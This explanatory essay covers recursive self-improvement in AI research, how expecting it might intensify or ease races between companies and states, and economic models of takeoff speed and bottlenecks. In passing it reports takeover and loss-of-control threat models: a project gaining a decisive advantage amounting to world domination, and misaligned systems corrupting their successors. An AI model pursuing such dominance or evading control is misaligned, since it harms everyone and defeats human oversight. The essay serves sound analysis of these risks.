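# How the prospect of self-improving AI changes the race to build it

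## Self-improving AI, races, and the argument that connects them

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. The companies that build the most capable models already use them for part of this research. If the gains compound, progress could speed up, and a developer a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a very large lead in capability. Some argue that this prospect already intensifies the race between companies and between states, meaning a competition in which each party gives up safety, time or money to avoid coming second. Others argue that it should ease the race, since a process that nobody can control threatens everyone, including whoever starts it.

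The word "recursive" comes from mathematics and programming, where a recursive function takes its own output as its next input. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained it with a family tree in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). To list your ancestors, you ask who your parents are, then ask the same about them, and keep going. With AI, someone asks a system to make a better system, then asks that "child" to make a better one.

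Everyday practice is much duller than a machine redesigning itself. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in *When AI builds itself* (2026). A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that turn data into a working model. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it a little text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option behind the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally have expected. The time saved goes towards building the next model, which will save more time if it is better at this kind of work.

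### Assistance, automation and acceleration

The crashed training jobs are an example of AI assistance, in which people decide what needs doing and check the result, and the AI does part of the work. That part can be large. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing.

Full automation would mean that AI systems do all of the research, including choosing what to investigate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish what AI can do from what companies let it do. They count AI research as automatable once AI can, without help, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still employ people after that point because of regulation or because it is slow to adopt new methods.

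Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing hardware, whether people or AI do the research. Full automation does not guarantee it. Suppose a fully automated laboratory needs 12 months for its first big improvement, and each improvement doubles its research speed. If each improvement also takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though the laboratory runs without people. If each improvement takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. The loop could also sustain itself while people still do some of the research, if the AI's share of the contribution grows strongly enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, roughly and from thin data, that the loop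 is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely and often misunderstand one another as a result. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. Scientific American, reporting on Anthropic's essay, described systems that do so "with little human input", which is a weaker requirement. The broad sense, which includes full automation, works best for studying races because rivals can react to partial automation too.

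The term "intelligence explosion" is even more ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, a mathematical property of some growth models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The second meaning is the one that matters to companies and governments, because such an acceleration could harm them even if capabilities remain finite.

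### From Good to Bostrom

The idea predates the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. (Cunningham and colleagues dispute the word "unquestionably", for the reason that the slowing laboratory illustrates.) Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. The urgency comes from humanity's need for help, and competition between builders plays no part in the argument.

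Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in work from 2001 and 2008, and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. He argued that human discoveries have always helped people make further discoveries, but the brain that makes them is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI that rewrote its own thinking procedures would be improving the source of its discoveries, so Yudkowsky thought its intelligence might rise extremely fast.

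In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, connected the speed of AI takeoff to the power a single project could gain. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, reports that he expected a feedback loop from that point and thought a fast or medium takeoff likely, without ruling out a slow one. He then asked whether a single project would get to dictate the future. A project could do so if it had what he called a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7* as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

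The speed of takeoff affects how much a lead matters. In past technological races, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of its closest rival. A rival six months behind would go through a decades-long takeoff almost alongside the leader, but if takeoff lasts only weeks, the leader may finish before the rival begins. Bostrom thought that one project could become dominant even if the takeoffs overlap, because a process that keeps accelerating can leave the follower far behind by the time the leader finishes.

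The same lead in months can mean a small or large lead in capability, depending on how fast capability grows. Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, six months apart. If capability, on whatever measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed with this picture in a dissent written for Grace's post. He observed that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical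 cases that a gradual takeoff could produce the same result.

More recent writers also think leads that fall well short of world domination matter. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, expect that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge in its industry. They also warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace.

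### The accelerant argument

From these ideas one can build an argument about how companies and states will behave:

1. Each gain by the leader speeds its next gain.
2. So an early lead is worth more than it would be in an ordinary technology.
3. So waiting costs more.
4. Rivals cannot see each other's progress and must guess.

Therefore competition intensifies before the loop has closed, that is, before AI systems can carry on the research without people.

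The claim that the leader's gains help it make further gains is recursive self-improvement applied to the leader. But followers' AI systems also help with research. The argument works only if the leader gets more help from its better system than a follower gets from a weaker one, or from buying, copying or stealing the leader's. Spillover, meaning any route by which a leader's advances reach its rivals, reduces the extra value of an early lead. If new methods leak within weeks, the developer that found them first has little advantage to build on.

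Waiting includes testing a model for three months before using it for research, or keeping a promise to pause. With an ordinary technology, a developer that waits three months loses three months of sales. If leads compound, it also loses whatever its head start would have grown into. Anthropic says that whoever continues while the others pause "could inherit the lead". *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, applies the argument to states. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons.

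Developers have to guess at each other's progress because much of what matters happens in internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. This uncertainty gives a developer a reason to hurry only if it thinks underestimating a rival is worse than overestimating one, since its guess could as easily be too low as too high. It may believe that underestimating a rival could lose it its place for good, while overestimating the rival would only cost money and reduce its safety margin somewhat. If so, it will plan for the stronger rival. The rival may do the same, notice the first developer's spending, and take it as confirmation of its own estimate.

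All of this concerns the expectation of acceleration, which is easy to confuse with acceleration itself. Imagine two companies whose AI systems double the speed of their research, so that each reaches its next milestone in half the time. Regulators and safety researchers have less time to keep up, but neither company has changed its conduct. Now imagine that the systems haven't sped up anything yet, but one company's directors expect them to within two years. They cut the testing period, borrow to buy hardware and stop publishing their methods. The expectation has already changed the company's behaviour, even if the loop later stalls.

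The two effects can look identical from outside, because a company that releases models more often may simply have better tools. Showing that the prospect of self-improvement intensifies competition requires finding someone who is giving up safety, time or money because of that prospect. The effects can also reinforce each other, since money spent in expectation of a self-improvement loop can help create one.

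The belief that self-improving AI is close can shape the race to build it, even if the belief is wrong, when AI companies act on it. Zittrain distrusts anyone who offers a firm timetable, and he reports some sceptics' view that current systems mostly match patterns in what has come before. But he also observes that many leaders of frontier AI companies think they are tantalisingly close to recursive self-improvement. Among states, the belief could do more than raise spending. Chan and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a rival's decisive lead might give others a motive to take or threaten pre-emptive action.

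### The argument for restraint

The same starting point supports a contrary argument:

1. The faster AI systems improve themselves, the less time and ability people have to check them.
2. Losing control of such systems would harm every party, the winner of the race included.
3. So coming first is worth less than it seems, and the value falls as the process gets faster.
4. So each party has a reason to hold back, and a reason to help its rivals do the same.

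Therefore the prospect of self-improvement eases competition, also before the loop has closed.

Chan and colleagues argue that as people take less part in AI research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could also corrupt the successors it helps to build. Anthropic similarly worries that the rare misbehaviour its own models show today could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control. These risks don't depend on which company or country owns the system, so a government that fears a rival's AI has reason to fear its own as well.

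The case for holding back has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, a developer holds back whatever its rivals do, because it thinks its own next step could be the disastrous one. In the weak form, it holds back only if the others do. Anthropic takes the weak position. It expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, and it thinks that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front. A single essay therefore contains both the case against waiting and the case for restraint without contradiction, because what the company would do depends on what it can know about the others.

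A party's response to the danger also depends a good deal on which outcomes it fears most. If a government thinks a rival's victory would be no better than a loss of control, the shared danger gives it no reason to drop out of the race alone, though it may still favour a joint halt. Aschenbrenner accepts that the danger is real and sees it as a reason to stay well ahead. He holds that the greatest risks come in a tight race, so every month of lead matters for safety too, presumably because a party with a comfortable lead can use some of that time for caution. Formal models of races represent a party's preferences by assigning a value to winning, to losing and to disaster.

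Hidden progress also makes restraint harder. A party that would stop if the others did has to know that they have stopped, and Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

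## The research feedback loop and the condition for acceleration

Suppose a company's AI systems can do all of its research. They propose changes to how models learn or run, test them, and keep what works. A better method lets the company run an existing model with less computing power or train a more capable one on the same hardware. The company then has more or better AI researchers to look for the next method. For example, if a new method halves the computing power needed to run a model, the company can run twice as many copies on the machines it already owns, and all of them can do research.

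This workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

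Even with 20 million researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds enough to the workforce to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that goes back to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the computation, A has tripled. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises over time t. L is the amount of research labour, whether from people or AI. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce improvements twice as fast. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly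 new ideas become harder to find.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of A, which is L^λ A^(−β). If β is above zero and the research team stays the same size, A grows by a smaller percentage each year. This pattern has held in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, where a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it can grow in proportion to A, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of copies that the same hardware can run. If L = kA, where k is a constant, the growth rate becomes k^λ A^(λ−β), which rises with A when λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If β is above zero, progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at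 a constant rate when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2/3, so r is 1.5. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1/3), and each eightfold rise in A doubles it. If the first eightfold rise takes two years, which is close to the recent pace, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. If β is instead 4/3, r is 0.75. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−1/3), and each eightfold rise in A halves it. If the first rise again takes two years, the second takes four and the third takes eight.

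In the accelerating case, the times add up to less than four years however many eightfold rises there are, so A becomes infinite within that period in the equation. No real process can do this. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited, so r must eventually drop below 1. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The research organisation Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumes room for efficiency gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation.

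The step from A to L also assumes that A measures how efficiently AI runs, since only then does labour grow in exact proportion to A. The available estimates of r use training efficiency instead. More efficient training produces more capable systems, which may or may not be worth as much as a larger number of systems. Chan and colleagues treat the two as equivalent but call this potentially questionable. If many mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, gains in capability may help research more than the equation implies.

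### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers companies where people still do part of the research. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. They draw an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects, multiply the elasticities along each loop that leads from A back to improvements in A, and add the products. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total is above 1, because when A rises by 1%, the flow of improvements must rise by more than 1% to increase A's growth rate.

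Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, existing methods can directly make new ones easier or harder to find. This loop has an elasticity of 1−β in the growth equation. In the second, which they call the core loop, better methods make AI more capable, and that AI then finds better methods.

In the earlier example where β is 2/3, the direct loop contributes 1/3. If a 1% improvement in methods makes AI 1% more capable, and this makes discovery 1% faster, the core loop contributes 1. The total is 1.33, so progress accelerates. In the example where β is 4/3, the direct loop contributes −1/3 and the total is only 0.67. If β is 2/3 but people do enough of the research that a 1% gain in capability makes discovery only 0.5% faster, the total is 0.83 and the acceleration can't sustain itself. If the same gain made discovery 0.8% faster, the total would be 1.13 and the loop would sustain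 itself, even though people still did some of the work.

These elasticities can change as AI improves, so a loop can be above the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than with others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". For example, if two procedures each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, even making that one free would just halve the total cost.

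The core loop also needs only the abilities useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. A developer could therefore get far ahead in writing algorithms well before it gained a similar lead in running a business, for example. That makes an early lead in AI research less valuable than it would be if all abilities improved together.

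### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill set out the main evidence on whether r is above 1 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and language models, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval, meaning the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right, runs from about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

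Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers that appeared in each field each year, and measured results with a single average rate of efficiency growth per field. Both measures are rough. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections that owe a great deal to computer vision. A single average growth rate can't show whether progress sped up when research effort increased. The estimates of λ average 1.4 across the three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

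The errors could make the estimate of r too low or too high. If academic research effort has grown more slowly than effort inside companies, including it would raise r, because the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort. But companies were also using much more computing power every year during this period. Chan and colleagues warn that the method may attribute gains to better algorithms when those gains also required the extra hardware, in which case r would be lower once the hardware stopped growing.

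Ho and Whitfill tried a second approach with figures from OpenAI since late 2022. Each year, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Based on OpenAI's budget, they treat computing as about two-thirds of the research input, which gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

Counting computing as a research input also makes the condition for acceleration stricter. After full automation, a rise in A multiplies the AI researchers but not the machines they run experiments on. If machines supply two-thirds of the research input, only the remaining third grows with A. Under the simple formula that Ho and Whitfill use as a baseline, this divides r by three, so even an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 0.6. People who expect an intelligence explosion often cite the range of 1.2 to 1.9,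 but they also need an argument for why computing won't hold research back.

### Experimental compute

AI researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas, mostly by training models. Ten times as many researchers might choose their experiments better, but they couldn't run ten times as many on the same machines. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee, each thinking 30 times faster. The main conclusion from the interviews was that, with this 900-fold increase in mental work, compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck.

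The severity of the bottleneck depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and the condition for acceleration is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits the total research effort however many AI researchers there are. The loop could then accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas became easier to find as A rose. But then human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider fairly implausible.

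Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The increase was large enough to suggest that compute and labour are good substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

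Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, on the assumption that researchers need to test ideas at close to the scale of the company's largest models. Those models have grown so fast that a single test costs more each year, even though compute has become cheaper. The price of an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet labour's share of spending has fallen. When a company spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting more expensive, it probably has no good replacement for it. They estimate σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

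So the two versions use the same companies and budgets but differ on whether what researchers need has become cheaper or more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the answer, and it changes the answer completely.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of research and development compute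 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first estimate is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but when they calculate compute prices another way, σ drops to 0.89, below the threshold.

Even if compute eventually limits the feedback loop, the loop might first compress years of software progress into months. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at the current pace would take about 12 days.

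One reader of the post objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which shouldn't happen if σ is well below 1. Davidson replied that this was a convincing objection to a formula based on raw compute, but a weaker one if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Both arguments raise the same practical question of how well small experiments predict what will work in large models.

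Researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, but small experiments may miss the most valuable discoveries. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago report that the algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at large scale are roughly the ones that need the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in pretraining, the main stage of training, has grown about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for this gap. Companies knew that their hardware would keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, and they might find some if they had to.

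A one-off improvement in predicting frontier results from smaller experiments wouldn't remove the bottleneck. Suppose experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale were good enough. The company could run a thousand times as many, but that number would then stay fixed while its AI workforce kept growing. If labour can't replace experiments, the predictions have to keep getting better for acceleration to continue. That could happen if more capable AI is also better at extrapolating, but nobody has shown that it would be.

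### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

Models also need data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more skilled than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly solved the lack of data by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This approach suits AI research, because an AI system can change training code, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less well, because feedback often requires slow and expensive experiments. A data shortage might therefore do more to confine an acceleration to certain fields than to prevent one.

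Ho and Whitfill say that an intelligence explosion looks less likely if most past improvement in software came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, whereas AI might help produce the practice problems and simulated environments used later in training. Experiments that vary algorithms and data separately could show which contributes more, and Ho and Whitfill would like companies and researchers to run them.

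Some research tasks may remain hard to automate long after the rest have been automated. If every project needs those tasks, they limit how fast research can go. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work, and AI does everything else instantly. Research then runs ten times faster than before, however many AI systems the company adds. It can go faster only if AI takes over more of the human part. If that part shrinks to a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times the original speed.

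*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this problem into a growth model. In the model, better methods increase the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of compute and reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The model also assumes that a surplus of work on one task can't fully make up for a shortage on another. Efficiency gains therefore help less and less while some tasks still require people, so continued acceleration depends on how quickly the human-only share shrinks. The growth equation with L = kA assumes full automation from the start, which makes r a poor guide to the years before full automation. Chan and colleagues say that no data yet show which tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much they would slow progress.

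Even a company with plenty of researchers and hardware has to wait for its training runs to finish, which can currently take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the effect of such delays with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the boost that better AI gives to research, counting only the fraction that survives testing and makes it into the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If this number is above 1, each improvement has a larger effect in the next generation of systems, but that increase arrives only once per development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, no matter how much research the company fits into the cycle.

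In Burtsev's model, fast progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because extra staff and hardware can speed up research without pushing the reproduction number above 1. A loop that has only just crossed that threshold may also look like ordinary progress at first. A company watching a rival's release dates could easily mistake one for the other.

A company can shorten the cycle by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, or by using better methods to reach the same capability in a shorter run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Competition might work against this, since a company that wants the most capable model has a reason to use its efficiency gains for a bigger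 run instead of a shorter one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow the loop.

### Loops through chips and money

Most of these arguments hold the amount of hardware fixed. AI can also help engineers design better chips, and advances in robotics could eventually let it automate more of their production. Both would increase the supply of compute and so relieve the shortage of experiments, but they take much longer than a change in software. A company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured before it reaches a data centre, and a large increase in chip production may require new factories, which take years to build.

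Money forms another loop, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors betting on future revenue currently finance most of what AI companies spend.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration can cause it together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes further software progress 0.8% faster, and a 1% improvement in chips does the same for chips. Each loop is below the threshold of 1, so each would fade by itself. But suppose a 1% improvement in either one also makes progress in the other 0.3% faster. When both improve by 1%, progress in each becomes 1.1% faster, which is above the threshold, so both accelerate.

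Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields like this one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, research and automation in one field make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. They ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated. It produced a singularity, meaning growth that reaches infinity in finite time, within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

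The six-year figure assumes that software research is already fully automated, and the infinity is a product of the equations. The more useful finding is that an r below 1 for software doesn't rule out acceleration, because other loops can make up the difference. But a company can run the software loop inside its own data centres, while the hardware loops depend on chipmakers that may also supply its rivals. A slower acceleration that depended on new chips would probably give a leader a smaller advantage than a fast one in software alone.

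Burtsev finds that separate companies can combine in the same way as separate research fields. An improvement at one company can reach others through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs, and what those companies then develop can help the first one. If enough of each improvement spreads, the whole industry can enter a self-amplifying regime even though no single company could alone.

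## How fast a takeoff could run, and how much warning it would give

Estimates of how long a takeoff would last range from minutes to decades, and writers disagree about what counts as fast. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Many later writers call a takeoff slow if it lasts several years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

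The length of a takeoff matters to companies and governments mainly because it limits their warning, the time between the first clear sign and the point when it is too late to respond.

### Sudden and local, or gradual and widespread

The older dispute was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be sudden and local, with one project's AI becoming able to improve itself and leaving everyone else behind. Hanson expected gradual change spread across the economy. If Hanson is right, people would see AI changing many industries well before any system was far beyond human ability, whereas on Yudkowsky's view the world could look ordinary until shortly before that point.

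Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as the heir to Hanson's side of the argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build slightly worse AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world. If incredibly powerful AI can make the world economy grow by 100% a year, an earlier generation might make it grow by 50%. He thought the earlier generation would probably arrive years before the incredibly powerful one.

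Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He made the testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual rate of around 3%, so it would be hard to miss. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Even if Christiano is right, economic statistics might not give much warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can fully replace people, and AI output triples every year while human output stays constant. Total output doubles in the year when AI output rises from the same as human output to three times as much. In the four years before that, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%. It almost doubles over those four years, so this case is on the border of what Christiano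 calls slow. But growth looks normal in the first year and is clearly abnormal only from the second, which ends just two years before the doubling year begins.

The economic signs could come even later if companies automate AI research before most other work. Chan and colleagues think companies may well do this, because AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work they know best. In that case, a company could be far into a takeoff while growth figures still looked ordinary.

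### Estimates from models of research

Later researchers have tried to predict takeoff speed by modeling the research process. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, discussed a feedback loop that runs on software improvements alone, which he called a "software-only singularity". Daniel Eth and Davidson examined that loop in more detail for Forethought in 2025. Their analysis begins when AI can do all AI research, and it holds hardware fixed. They count software as having doubled when improvements to it help research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would.

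AI efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote. They guess that the huge new workforce would cut this to a month or two, and that with gains in capability as well, the first doubling might take one month. The pace after that depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the second takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth less than eight. Because the doublings keep getting shorter at this rate, infinitely many of them add up to only about 81 days, which is when the equation reaches infinity.

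If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The second takes 41 days and the fifth 100. This loop is fading, but software still improves about 30-fold in its first ten months. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly similar to a year of current progress from software, hardware and spending combined. The loop would also begin with systems that can already replace human researchers, so everyone else could find it hard to keep up even as the loop fades.

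Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. The evidence includes central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed limits) and 1.4 for image recognition. They raise the range because these studies leave out both new capabilities and the improvements made after the main training run, each of which might double r. Both adjustments are little more than guesses, and the top of the range depends heavily on them.

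Davidson and Tom Houlden went on to estimate how large a software-driven explosion would be. Their Forethought model has four main inputs:

- the speed-up when a company first deploys fully automated researchers
- the returns to research effort
- the distance between those first systems and the limits of software
- the loss from having many researchers work in parallel

They think a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they see about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means the recent yearly progress from better software and growing computing power combined, though the explosion would have to achieve it through software alone.

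Davidson and Houlden illustrate such gains with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of the effect of a million-fold improvement in software. A company might start with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and end with 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Their estimate of the limits of software is especially speculative, because it came from asking various people how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. When a reader challenged the estimate, Davidson agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

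### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues made a simpler calculation by averaging Ho and Whitfill's published estimates for three fields of AI. This gives a λ (the benefit from extra researchers) of 1.40 and a β (how quickly ideas become harder to find) of 1.01. With full automation, the growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A makes growth about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

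The first doubling takes 4.5 months in their calculation, because software improvements have recently been doubling training efficiency at that rate. Each later doubling takes less time, and growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

"Ten times faster" describes only the speed at the end of the 17 months. The 8.5 doublings of software progress in that period would take a little over three years at today's pace. The result assumes that r stays at its estimated level throughout and that no shortage of computing power, data or anything else slows the work.

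The answer changes a lot with λ, even when r stays the same. The same method gives about 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, the highest value Ho and Whitfill consider realistic, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

The starting speed matters even more. The calculation begins at today's pace, but full automation would suddenly give a company the equivalent of millions of researchers. If that workforce first cut the doubling time to one month, as Eth and Davidson suppose, progress would reach ten times today's pace in a little over two months at the average λ and β. The timetable therefore depends as much on the effect of the first deployment as on the more familiar question of whether r is above 1.

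### The time for one trip round the loop

These calculations treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what happens if each cycle of improvement takes time. He calls the length of a cycle the generation time, which includes the time needed to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work on research.

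Suppose that each generation of AI adds the square of its capability, and that a generation takes six months. A system with a capability of 2 produces one with 2 + 4 = 6. The next has 6 + 36 = 42, the one after that has 1,806, and the fourth, after two years, has more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of years. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with t measured in generations, reaches infinity after three months, before the first generation is complete.

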